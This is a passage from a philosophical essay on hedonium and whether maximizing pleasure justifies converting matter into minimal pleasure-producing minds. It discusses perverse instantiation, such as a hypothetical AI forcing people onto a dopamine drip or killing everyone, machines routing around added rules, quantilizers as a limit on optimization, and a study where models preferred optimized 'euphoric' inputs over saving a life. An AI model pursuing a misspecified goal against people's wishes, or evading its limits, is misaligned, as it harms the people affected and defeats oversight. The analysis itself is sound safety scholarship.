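Yudkowsky uses the term *edge instantiation* for a related difficulty. The best solution to a problem as stated is often extreme, and extreme solutions are especially likely to leave out something that the person stating the problem forgot to mention. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has similarly argued that when a goal depends on only some of the variables a machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extreme values.

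Hedonium is a clear example, because a machine scored only on pleasure can eliminate memory, company and contact with the outside world without lowering its score.

Adding requirements won't make the machine build anything like a complete simulated person unless the programmers manage to list nearly everything that distinguishes one from a stripped-down realizer. Take the earlier figures of 1,000 joules for the person and 1 joule for the realizer. Suppose the programmers require memory, a companion and some knowledge of the outside world, and each requirement can be met with as little as 5 more joules. The machine then builds minds that use 16 joules, with the shortest memory that counts as a memory and the least responsive companion that counts as a companion.

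The 16-joule minds might still be better than the 1-joule ones. Adding requirements can help, but a powerful search will exploit whatever the list leaves out, and programmers who knew what was missing would already have added it.

### What else people seem to value

Muehlhauser and Helm claim that human values are complex, and like other critics they take people's dislike of hedonium as a sign of this.

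People may value variety as well as pleasure. Hardly anyone would choose to repeat the best ten seconds of their life forever, even if the moment were guaranteed to always feel new. They may also value relationships, since they usually want their friends to like them, not just to feel liked. People also seem to value contact with reality. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give someone any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, because they want to write a novel or climb a mountain, not merely have the experience of doing so.

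Hedonists reply that all of these things are normally good ways of getting pleasure. Friends cheer people up, true beliefs help them avoid nasty surprises, and variety keeps them from getting bored. It is unsurprising that people become attached to things that have been so useful to them. But hedonium can't get lonely or bored, so a hedonist would say it doesn't need friends or variety. When people imagine the endless loop, they may be imagining how they themselves would feel after the thousandth repetition.

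This reply seems quite convincing about variety. It works less well for relationships and reality, because some examples, such as the man whose colleagues secretly laugh at him, already rule out any loss of pleasure. A hedonist has to say that people who think he has lost something are mistaken, perhaps because they can't help imagining him finding out. Whether that kind of explanation succeeds is important to the case for accepting hedonium.

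Muehlhauser and Helm also offer evidence from psychology, though not all of it supports their argument. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for an explanation. Most of the men didn't notice, and they gave reasons for preferring a face they had just rejected. One said he liked her smile, although he had originally chosen a woman who wasn't smiling.

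Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people don't know their own desires very well, which makes those desires hard to specify. But if people are bad at explaining a choice they made a few seconds ago, we should also be less confident in their explanations of why they dislike hedonium. They might be right that something is missing but wrong about what it is, or they might have invented the missing thing to justify a feeling of disgust.

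The evidence from brain research has a similar weakness. Muehlhauser and Helm describe several brain systems that assign value in different ways, some based on habit and some on planning, with results that depend on what a person is looking at or already owns. This shows that the brain's method of valuing things is complicated, but a complicated method could still track something as simple as pleasure. For example, the brain uses many cues to judge distance, including shadows and the difference between the two eyes' views, but distance itself is simple. Muehlhauser and Helm even suggest that people's values might become simpler if they had more information and could choose their own desires.

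### Images that maximize a score

Searching for the input that a neural network scores highest can turn up something very unlike the ordinary inputs it classifies well. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that an image classifier would label with as much confidence as possible. The classifier was good at labeling ordinary photographs, but it also labeled some of the resulting images as familiar objects with over 99% confidence when they looked to people like television static or abstract patterns.

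Researchers have since tried something closer to hedonium. In 2026, Richard Ren and colleagues measured what they call "functional wellbeing" in AI models, leaving open whether any of the models is conscious. They showed a model records of two conversations, presented as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad" (Williams 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*). They calculated a score for each experience from many such choices. In the researchers' own summary, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, the highest-scoring experiences listed are conversations in which users share something positive about their lives, and the lowest are attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

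They then searched for inputs that a model would prefer as strongly as possible, which they call "euphorics". One text euphoric reads like a list of pleasant things, such as warm sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. In contrived tests, models chose euphoric text over saving a human life. Other euphorics are images that look like noise to people, but models describe them as showing kittens, baby pandas and a smiling woman with a baby.

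*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an online guide to the study, describes how the images develop from random noise through 500 small adjustments. For one model, the score started at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after around 75 steps, and settled near +4.5. When the researchers asked models to rank 30 images together with 644 descriptions of events, the models ranked the euphoric images above at least 97% of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured".

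The search used only the model's choices between pairs, but other measures improved too. According to the same guide, models' average rating of their own happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and the share of test conversations that were not clearly negative rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. In another test, a model could press any of four unlabeled buttons, one of which showed it a euphoric image. Over 100 rounds, three models chose that button 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

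In *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), Ren says that the optimized images seem to make a model "very euphoric and very happy". The researchers argue that the measures would not all improve together unless they reflected the same underlying thing. That is reasonable, but that thing needn't resemble pleasure. A model that mistakes static for a lovely picture of kittens might also choose it, write more cheerfully about it, and say that it feels happy. In that case, the search has exploited an error in the model's perception, as it did with the image classifier.

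The guide also reports that a euphoric image made for one model has little or no effect on another, which suggests that the images exploit quirks of a particular network. But this doesn't rule out something like pleasure either, because an electrode placed in exactly the right spot to cause pleasure in one person's brain might do nothing in the same spot in another's.

Williams finds that the study's basic measure doesn't show whether a model's choices reflect preferences, judgments about what is good, or its portrayal of a character, none of which requires a state that works like pleasure. Across 42 models, the average correlation between these choices and the models' ratings of their own happiness was 0.47, so each measure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other on average. The researchers could also predict a model's choices from its internal activity almost as well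 as from its earlier choices (82.9% against 84.6% accuracy), but they didn't change that activity to see whether the model's behavior would change.

The button test may not measure enjoyment, since research has found that rats will work hard for a brain stimulus without showing any sign of enjoying it. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Gioino that it is unclear whether models like these have any welfare. Even if they do, their apparent expressions of feeling might come from a system playing the role of a helpful assistant.

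*Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* says that a successful intervention should improve several signs of welfare together without damaging the model's ability to register whether it is succeeding or failing. The guide reports that euphoric images caused no meaningful drop on standard tests of ability, but a model can still solve math problems after it has lost the ability to tell a good conversation from a bad one. If the same conversations get better scores when an image is present, the model may be enjoying them more, or the image may have damaged its ability to judge them.

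These experiments support one step in the critics' argument quite well, which is that searching for the maximum quickly leads to inputs unlike anything in ordinary use. But they can't show that the score no longer tracks what matters, because nobody has an independent way to measure what matters in a language model.

### Whether a capable machine would notice

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued in 2014 that stories about perverse instantiation describe machines that couldn't exist. His main example is an AI that tries to make everyone happy by forcing them onto a dopamine drip. To do this against their will, it has to understand people extremely well, so it knows that they hate the plan and that its programmers never intended it. Yet it trusts its own inference that "happiness" means the drip over all this evidence.

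Loosemore thinks such a machine would be far too unreliable to be dangerous. If it ignores overwhelming evidence of a mistake in its reasoning about happiness, it will presumably do the same when reasoning about engineering or military strategy. A sensible machine would treat everyone's horror as a sign that its reasoning had gone wrong.

The standard reply is that knowing what someone intended is different from wanting to do it. *Superintelligence 12* summarizes Bostrom's version, in which the machine knows what its programmers meant, but its goal is to make people smile. People can likewise understand that a taste for sugar evolved because it helped their ancestors find scarce energy, and still want dessert when they have eaten enough.

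Which side is right depends on how the machine represents its goal. Loosemore has a good point if the goal is an English sentence that the machine has to interpret, because a competent reader uses context to work out what a sentence means. But in Hibbard's plan the goal is a number produced by a trained recognizer, which leaves nothing to interpret. The machine is right about what gets a high score, so learning that people are horrified doesn't correct any error in its reasoning.

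De Blanc's agent falls in between. When its world model changes, it has to decide which new states count as enjoyment, and its programmers' intentions could help. But his rule compares only the predictions of the old and new models, so the agent would need a different rule to use those intentions.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* offers a simpler version of Loosemore's objection. Suppose someone asks a machine to make ten paperclips without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. If the machine can't understand the part about disturbing the world, the commenter sees no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips". This inference seems weak, because avoiding disturbance requires knowing which of the machine's countless effects people would mind, while checking for ten paperclips only requires looking at ten small objects.

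Even a machine built to follow its programmers' intentions might not be able to tell whether they wanted hedonium, because people who ask for more pleasure have rarely thought about minds without memory or companions. If the programmers were all like Pearce's classical utilitarians, they might have meant hedonium.

### Settling for less than the maximum

If the danger comes from searching too hard, one remedy is to search less. The economist Herbert Simon observed that people usually accept a good enough option instead of looking for the best one. He called this *satisficing*. Several commenters on *Superintelligence 12* want machines to work this way.

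A goal of producing only enough of something is surprisingly hard to specify. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After making them, it might be 99.9% sure that there are ten. Building better instruments to count them again could raise this to 99.99%. Because the agent has no other goal, even that tiny improvement is worth any amount of resources. An agent that accepts any plan above some threshold avoids this problem, but nothing stops it from choosing a plan that goes far beyond the threshold, such as converting a galaxy into hedonium to produce enough pleasure.

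Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more precise kind of limit called a *quantilizer*. It starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those people would come up with, and ranks them by score. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q. If there are 10,000 plans and q is 1%, it picks one of the best 100.

The quantilizer limits the harm a flawed scoring method can cause. However one measures harm, the average harm from its choices is at most 1/q times the average harm from picking an ordinary plan at random. In the earlier example, one design in 10,000 is a fake that scores 100. An engineer who tests enough designs and takes the highest score will almost certainly choose a fake. A quantilizer with a q of 1% picks at random from the top 1% of designs, where one in a hundred is a fake, so it chooses a fake only 1% of the time.

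Quantilizing gives up some expected value in return for this protection. If real value follows a bell curve and the scores are accurate, a plan drawn from the top 1% averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 100,000 plans averages about 4.4. The limit on risk also weakens when the quantilizer makes a series of choices. With a q of 1%, a disaster that takes two coordinated steps can become up to 10,000 times as likely as under ordinary planning. The outcome also depends on the range of plans the quantilizer starts with. If ordinary plans for increasing pleasure include parties, better painkillers and shorter working hours, it will probably never make hedonium, whether or not hedonium would be good.

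Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that rules, another possible way to limit a machine, would work. If programmers add a rule from outside the machine's goals, the machine has a reason to get around it. If they make the rule part of its goals, they have to define words like "harm", which raises the same difficulties as defining "pleasure". A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests limiting the energy that a machine can use. For hedonium, this would leave the design unchanged, so a machine with a mistaken idea of pleasure would still build worthless copies, only fewer of them.

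Muehlhauser and Helm prefer to improve the goal, and suggest that a machine might act on the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have. This would let people correct a mistake about pleasure without having to foresee it. But someone has to decide whose values to start from and how to work out what they would become, and different people's values might never converge. The proposal also might not prevent hedonium, since people who knew more might want it.

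For anyone who takes hedonism seriously, the main drawback of all these limits is the pleasure they might prevent. Given the earlier figures, an agent that aims only to maximize expected pleasure should limit itself to complete simulated people only if it puts the chance that the stripped-down realizers produce pleasure below one in a thousand. Anyone who would keep the limit when the chance is higher has to explain why such a large possible gain shouldn't decide the matter.

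## The case that hedonium is what hedonism implies

A hedonist can agree that a machine rewarded for smiles would be a disaster and still think that a machine with a correct test for pleasure should fill the universe with it. The argument has five premises:

1. Only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain is bad in itself.
2. How good a pleasure is depends only on how pleasant it is and how long it lasts, not on who feels it or what surrounds it.
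3. The values of separate pleasures add up.
4. The best use of resources is the one that produces the most good.
5. Some simple system produces more pleasure per unit of resources than people do.

It follows that the best use of resources is to build as much of the most efficient such system as possible, which is hedonium. Hedonism is only the first premise, so a hedonist can avoid the conclusion by rejecting one of the others.

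Anyone who values friendship or knowledge for its own sake denies that only pleasure is good. A negative utilitarian, who thinks morality is about ending suffering, has no duty to create pleasure. John Stuart Mill accepted hedonism but ranked pleasures by quality as well as quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the better of two pleasures was the one that most people who had experienced both would prefer. Feldman also denies that only the amount of pleasure matters, because he adjusts a pleasure's value for truth or desert. People who care about average happiness reject maximizing the total. Bostrom rejects unconditional maximizing because he would keep the Milky Way for people, and Armstrong doubts that a system simple enough to deserve the name "hedonium" could be happy.

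Pearce is the best-known writer to draw the conclusion, though he says more about what classical utilitarianism implies than about whether to act on it. He writes that, on the face of it, classical utilitarians would have a duty to work for a utilitronium shockwave even if the technology were centuries or millennia away. He also thinks classical utilitarians may warrant more worry than negative utilitarians, though people often fear that the latter would welcome human extinction. A negative utilitarian's work is finished once nobody suffers, whereas a classical utilitarian seems committed to converting everyone into utilitronium.

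However, he thinks even strict classical utilitarians should aim for "gradients of bliss" for the foreseeable future. People would still feel better at some times than at others, but their worst moments would be better than our best. Intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, which a uniformly rewarded brain can't do, so hedonium couldn't maintain itself. If it needs repairs, a hedonist has a reason to keep some less blissful minds to maintain it, though perhaps very few.

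### Whether pleasure is good by definition

In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, the philosopher Rawlette argues for the first premise from the meaning of "good". She imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. After the colors, sounds and smells, two qualities are left, which the scientist can describe only as good and bad. Rawlette concludes that people get their idea of intrinsic goodness from the good quality, and that to be intrinsically good just is to have that quality.

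G. E. Moore had argued against definitions of this kind. He thought "good" and "pleasant" can't mean the same thing, because "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question while "Is pleasure pleasant?" does not. Rawlette replies that the first question seems open because "good" has several meanings. A pleasure can be good in itself but bad overall because of its consequences. But if someone claimed that pleasant feelings were intrinsically bad in every way, we would suspect they meant something else by "pleasant".

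She seems right about that, but it shows only that pleasure is good in some way. Claiming that friendship is intrinsically bad in every way would be almost as strange. And someone who says that knowledge is good in itself may be wrong, but they don't seem to be contradicting themselves, as they would be if "intrinsically good" meant "pleasant". Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all arguments from how pleasure feels show at most that pleasure is enough for value, not that nothing else has value.

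Rawlette also argues that a pleasure's surroundings don't affect how good it is in itself. If a torturer's pleasure feels as good as that of someone nursing an injured bird, she thinks the two are equally good in themselves. The torturer's enjoyment is still terrible overall, because a person who enjoys torture is a danger to everyone else. Hedonium wouldn't be a danger to anyone once it existed, so on her view no harm would offset its pleasure.

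It also doesn't matter whose pleasure it is. When Rawlette is in pain, it seems to her that the pain gives anyone who could help a reason to do so, not just her. She also thinks someone is the same person over time because of connections among experiences, beliefs and desires, and she doubts that these connections could make one future pleasure more important than another. If they can't, a mind with no memory and no future isn't worse for lacking them, as long as it feels just as good.

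Her evidence that pleasures can be added is weaker. She cites research by Michel Cabanac and others, in which people rated very different pleasures and displeasures on one scale and then tended to choose whatever gave them the highest total. This suggests that people can add up their own pleasures, but it is little evidence that the pleasures of two minds can be added when nobody has felt both.

Carlsmith's *Against meta-ethical hedonism* attacks a broader argument that he associates with Rawlette and Pearce. According to this argument, people know that pleasure is good as directly as they know what red looks like. They don't know any other value this directly, so pleasure is the only value they are justified in believing in.

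Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that people have this direct contact with their own experience. If goodness is something beyond the natural world, feeling pleasure puts someone in contact with pleasure, but not with the further fact that it is good. People would be just as sure that pleasure was good even if goodness belonged to eating bricks instead. If goodness is part of the natural world, someone could know exactly how pleasure feels and still have to work out whether "good" refers to that feeling or to something else.

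This is a good objection to treating the feeling as proof, but it doesn't show that hedonism is false. Carlsmith says there are plenty of interesting arguments for hedonism. Rawlette could also reply that she has done the work he asks for by explaining how the word "good" gets its meaning. Her explanation would then have to account for why people who call friendship good in itself seem to make sense.

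### Picturing hedonium from the inside

Carlsmith isn't a hedonist, but he thinks contempt for hedonium is foolish. People picture a rat on a heroin drip, but if they could experience optimal pleasure, he writes, it would seem like "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love", and then something far beyond that.

Bostrom says something similar about people in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what would be left to do if technology had solved every practical problem. According to *Book Review*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he asks readers not to dismiss a life of perfect artificial bliss too quickly. It disgusts them because the nearest things they know, such as drugs and pornography, are shallow, but perfect bliss needn't be. On Rawlette's theory, the disgust wouldn't count, because the value of a situation depends on the feelings of those in it, not on how other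 people feel when they imagine it.

Picturing hedonium from the outside clearly explains some of the resistance to it. A surgeon who looked at Anna's brain while she enjoyed her soup would see only wet tissue, and nobody thinks her enjoyment is worth less because of that. But if this were the whole explanation, people should stop objecting once they are told that hedonium feels wonderful from the inside.

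One of Carlsmith's own examples suggests that they might not. Phoebe is a physicist who loves her family and has signed a public declaration that nobody may put her in an experience machine. Allan, a hedonist, drugs her and puts her in one anyway, leaving behind an android that her family can't tell from her. She now has more pleasure and less pain, but her family is simulated and her physics is wrong. Her neighbor Wendell knows all this and wants to break the machine open with an axe.

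As Carlsmith describes it, Wendell objects to Allan overriding Phoebe's refusal, however good she feels. This objection counts heavily against turning unwilling people into hedonium, but it doesn't apply to converting a lifeless rock, which can't refuse.

A fairer test would leave out the kidnapping. Suppose an agent could fill one empty galaxy with hedonium that feels sublime and another with a civilization that is also happy but has less total pleasure. Many people would probably still think the civilization better. If so, they are objecting to something other than how hedonium looks from outside, though they could still be wrong.

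The inside view also has problems. In the postings collected by HedWeb, Pearce mentions that stimulating a certain part of the cortex makes people find everything funny, and he thinks this would include their own child drowning. He says they would be misrepresenting what was in front of them. Similarly, a blissful mind might feel that nothing was missing even if something was, so its approval would be poor evidence about what mattered besides how it felt.

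Carlsmith's description may also be too generous. Laughter, victory and love seem to belong to minds that have jokes, rivals and other people. The most efficient realizer might have none of these, and if faint pleasures are the most efficient, it might feel no better than a warm bath. People who like the idea of hedonium can make the same mistake. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* opposes hedonium, but admits that trying to see its appeal brings to mind simulated people who meet, learn and create works of art. There is little reason to expect maximized pleasure to look like that.

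### The mollusc and the oyster

Philosophers discussed lives of simple pleasure long before anyone thought of hedonium. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would be content to live his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without memory, knowledge, judgment or reasoning. Protarchus could not remember having enjoyed anything, look forward to enjoying anything, or even judge that he was enjoying himself now. Socrates says this would be the life of a mollusc, and Protarchus has no answer.

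This is very close to Bostrom's machine, which also keeps the pleasure and removes the memory. Protarchus gets the greatest pleasures there are, so the case is about richness rather than intensity. Richness here means everything besides the pleasure that normally goes on in a mind enjoying something.

A hedonist can answer Protarchus by distinguishing feeling a pleasure from being aware of it, as Ben Bramble does in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016). Bramble quotes Daniel Haybron's example of someone who lives with a whining refrigerator and stops noticing it. When the noise stops, the person realizes how unpleasant it was and that they have a headache. If people can feel bad without knowing it, the mollusc can presumably feel good without judging that it does.

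This answers only part of what Socrates says. Protarchus may grant that the mollusc feels wonderful and still not want its life. Socrates also argues that nobody would choose a life of thought without any pleasure, and that a mixture is better than either. A hedonist can agree if thinking adds to the pleasure, for example through happy memories. But the life Protarchus is considering already has the greatest pleasures, so a hedonist has to call his reluctance a mistake. Perhaps Protarchus imagines missing his memory, which the mollusc would never do.

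The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart changed the example in *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He compared a million-year life full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an oyster-like life that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. Each hour of the second life is worth a little, so if it lasts long enough, it will be worth more than the first. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this conclusion repugnant, but he accepted it.

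He wasn't a hedonist, since he also counted knowledge, virtue and love as good. His conclusion depends on adding up value over time, and it follows for anyone who thinks each hour of faint pleasure is worth some fixed amount. So people who dislike the conclusion may have a reason to reject adding up value this way, but not to reject hedonism in particular.

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp's 1997 book on Mill, and BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces it. An angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful, cheerful and popular and will die at 77. The other is the life of an oyster whose only experience is a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The soul doesn't want the oyster's life, so the angel offers to make it as long as the soul likes.

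If pleasures add, the soul can get more pleasure from the oyster's life than from Haydn's by asking for enough time. Suppose the average moment of Haydn's 77 years is 10,000 times as pleasant as the oyster's. The oyster's total passes Haydn's after 77 × 10,000 = 770,000 years and keeps growing, yet most people would still choose Haydn's life.

| Life | Intensity of pleasure | Length | What is missing |
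|---|---|---|---|
| Plato's mollusc | The greatest possible | A whole life | Memory, knowledge, judgment, reasoning |
| McTaggart's oyster-like life | Barely more than the pain | As long as necessary | Virtue, love, most of consciousness |
| Crisp's oyster | Mild | As long as the soul likes | Everything in Haydn's life except mild pleasure |

If intense pleasure takes few resources to produce, hedonium resembles a great many of the molluscs, and objections to the oyster's feeble pleasure don't apply to it. It resembles a great many oysters if faint pleasure yields the most total pleasure from the same resources.

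Choosing a life also differs from deciding what to do with matter. The soul has to live the life it picks, so it might reasonably want an interesting one, whereas an agent that builds hedonium isn't choosing a life for itself. Someone could therefore choose to be Haydn and still think that a galaxy of contented oysters would contain more good than Haydn's life.

### How hedonists answer the oyster

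Crisp himself is sympathetic to hedonism. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), he asks philosophers to take it more seriously, and blames its decline on the experience machine and the old complaint that it is a "philosophy of swine". He answers the complaint roughly by arguing that how enjoyable an experience is needn't equal its intensity multiplied by its length. Someone who knew both lives might find composing a symphony more enjoyable than any amount of floating in a bath. A hedonist could then choose Haydn's life because it was more enjoyable, without claiming that music was good in itself.

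A thousand experiences could be arranged in order from composing a symphony to the warm bath, each only slightly less enjoyable than the one before. If no amount of the bath can match the symphony, then at some step no amount of one experience can match a fixed amount of the one before it, although the two are almost equally enjoyable. Such a step is hard to believe in, but it is also hard to believe that a long enough bath is better than Haydn's life. This objection may therefore not persuade anyone who already prefers Haydn's life to the oyster's, however long the oyster lives.

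If Crisp is right, producing very faint pleasure is not the best use of a galaxy, however much of it there is. But his view wouldn't rule out hedonium made of pleasures as great as Haydn's, if an engineer could produce them without recreating the rest of Haydn.

Feldman imagines a man, Porky, who spends many happy years having sex with pigs and has no friends, knowledge or other pleasures. Some hedonists insist that Porky's life goes very well for him. Bramble thinks it doesn't, and that a hedonist can explain why.

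Part of Bramble's explanation is that Porky's pleasures may be less pleasant than they seem. An orgasm comes on suddenly, in a definite place, and is hard to miss. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly, spread through a person's whole experience, and keep attention on something other than the pleasure itself. Bramble suggests that people notice nearly all of a bodily pleasure but only a small part of these others. If he is right, an engineer who copied the pleasures people notice most easily would not be copying the most pleasant ones.

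Bramble also claims that an exact repeat of an earlier pleasure adds nothing to how well a person's life goes. An old pleasure can still be useful, as when morning coffee gets someone ready for the day, and many apparent repeats have something new in them. But once Porky has had the few kinds of pleasure that pigs can give him, more years of them don't improve his life. The same would be true of the oyster, so the extra time the angel offers would be worthless.

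An engineer could get around this apparently serious problem for hedonium, because Bramble's rule only covers repeats within one life. If a single mind has the same blissful moment 1,000 times, it benefits once, but if 1,000 minds each have that moment once, there are 1,000 benefits, because it is new to all of them. If benefits to different minds add up, his version of hedonism implies that it is better to create minds that last for a moment and are then replaced by others. To avoid this, a hedonist would have to say that a pleasure is worth less because someone else has already had it. That is much harder to believe than Bramble's rule, since nobody thinks a child's first taste of chocolate is worth less because other children have already tasted it.

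### If "pleasure" works like "water"

Critics say that people who valued pleasure never meant anything like hedonium. One reply draws on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1970s that a word like "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the familiar samples. People used the word for thousands of years before anyone knew that this nature was H₂O. Ice on a distant moon is water even though nobody will ever drink it, and a clear, good-tasting liquid with a different chemistry would not be water.

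If "pleasure" works in this way, it refers to whatever underlies familiar cases such as Anna enjoying her soup. Her smile and her report only helped people identify those cases. A silent block with the same underlying nature would have pleasure in the ordinary sense of the word, even if that would surprise everyone who used the word.

However, the familiar samples may not settle which underlying nature "pleasure" refers to. In the earlier example, two brain processes occurred together in every person, and a device had only one of them. Since every sample has both processes, pointing at the samples doesn't tell us which one the word refers to. A digital mind may have plenty of pleasure if the word refers to a pattern of computation, but it has none if the word refers to a kind of brain chemistry. There may not even be a single underlying nature, just as "jade" turned out to cover two different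 minerals.

Kripke thought that something can look and taste like water without being water, but that anything that feels like pain is pain. If the same is true of pleasure, whether a silent block has pleasure depends only on whether the block feels good.

The comparison also leaves open whether hedonium would be valuable. Ice on a distant moon is water, but it is no use to someone who values water because she is thirsty. Carlsmith's objection applies here too, because finding out what pleasure is made of wouldn't tell us whether that is what matters.

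### Dividing the universe when unsure

Bostrom's compromise, which reserves only the Milky Way for people, is meant for an AI instructed to do whatever is morally right. Haggstrom gives another example of how such instructions could end badly for people. The AI might discover that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The best possible total would then be zero, so the AI would try to kill everyone. People report being mostly happy, but Haggstrom thinks evolution could have given them false beliefs about that.

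He objected to the compromise because hedonium elsewhere does not excuse a worse outcome here. This objection is convincing if everyone knows that hedonism is true, but if they are unsure, the preserve also protects against the possibility that hedonism is false.

Suppose someone thinks hedonism is 40% likely to be true. The only alternative she takes seriously is a view on which varied civilizations are valuable and hedonium has no value. She scores each possible future from 0 to 1 on both views. On the second view, filling one galaxy with civilizations is enough to score 0.9, because further galaxies mostly add more of the same.

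| Future | Score if hedonism is true | Score if the other view is true | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium everywhere | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Hedonium everywhere except the Milky Way | Almost 1 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Civilizations everywhere | Almost 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The compromise easily has the highest expected score. But if a second galaxy of civilizations is worth as much as the first, the Milky Way scores only about one part in a hundred billion on the second view. The compromise's expected score then falls to 0.40, and the best choice is to have civilizations everywhere. When value is proportional to the number of galaxies on both views, the reasons for or against hedonium are the same in every empty galaxy, and no small preserve can satisfy both views.

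Scoring both views from 0 to 1 also assumes that they have equally much at stake. Haggstrom's figures for the Milky Way alone were 10^24 thriving beings in the preserve or 10^45 even happier ones without it. Suppose we count beings instead, and treat one of either kind as equally valuable on the view that favors it. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that hedonism is true is then worth 10^36 beings, a trillion times as many as the preserve could hold. Anyone who compares the views this way has to give up the Milky Way even if she is almost certain that hedonism is false. There is no agreed way to make the comparison, so uncertainty alone doesn't favor either the compromise or hedonium.

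In one of the HedWeb postings, Pearce treats his own version of the compromise as a political bargain among utilitarians. He expects that negative utilitarians wouldn't mind distant hedonium if nobody suffered, and that most preference utilitarians wouldn't mind it either, though he wonders whether this is too optimistic. Someone who wants distant galaxies for art or new kinds of minds would mind. Negative utilitarians might too, if a manufacturing flaw could turn hedonium into dolorium.

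Another way to deal with the uncertainty is to wait. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", in which a safe civilization might spend centuries on questions like this before doing anything irreversible. A civilization that waits can still turn itself into hedonium later, whereas converting now would leave no one able to reverse the decision. The review of *Deep Utopia* similarly treats perfect bliss as something people could always choose later if they ran out of better things to do.

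A hedonist would lose little by waiting. If the probes will travel for billions of years, a delay of 1,000 years is less than a millionth of the journey. If she thinks the current design has a 50% chance of feeling anything, she should accept that delay to raise the chance to 51%. She has more reason to worry that people who have thought about hedonium for 1,000 years might decide not to make any.
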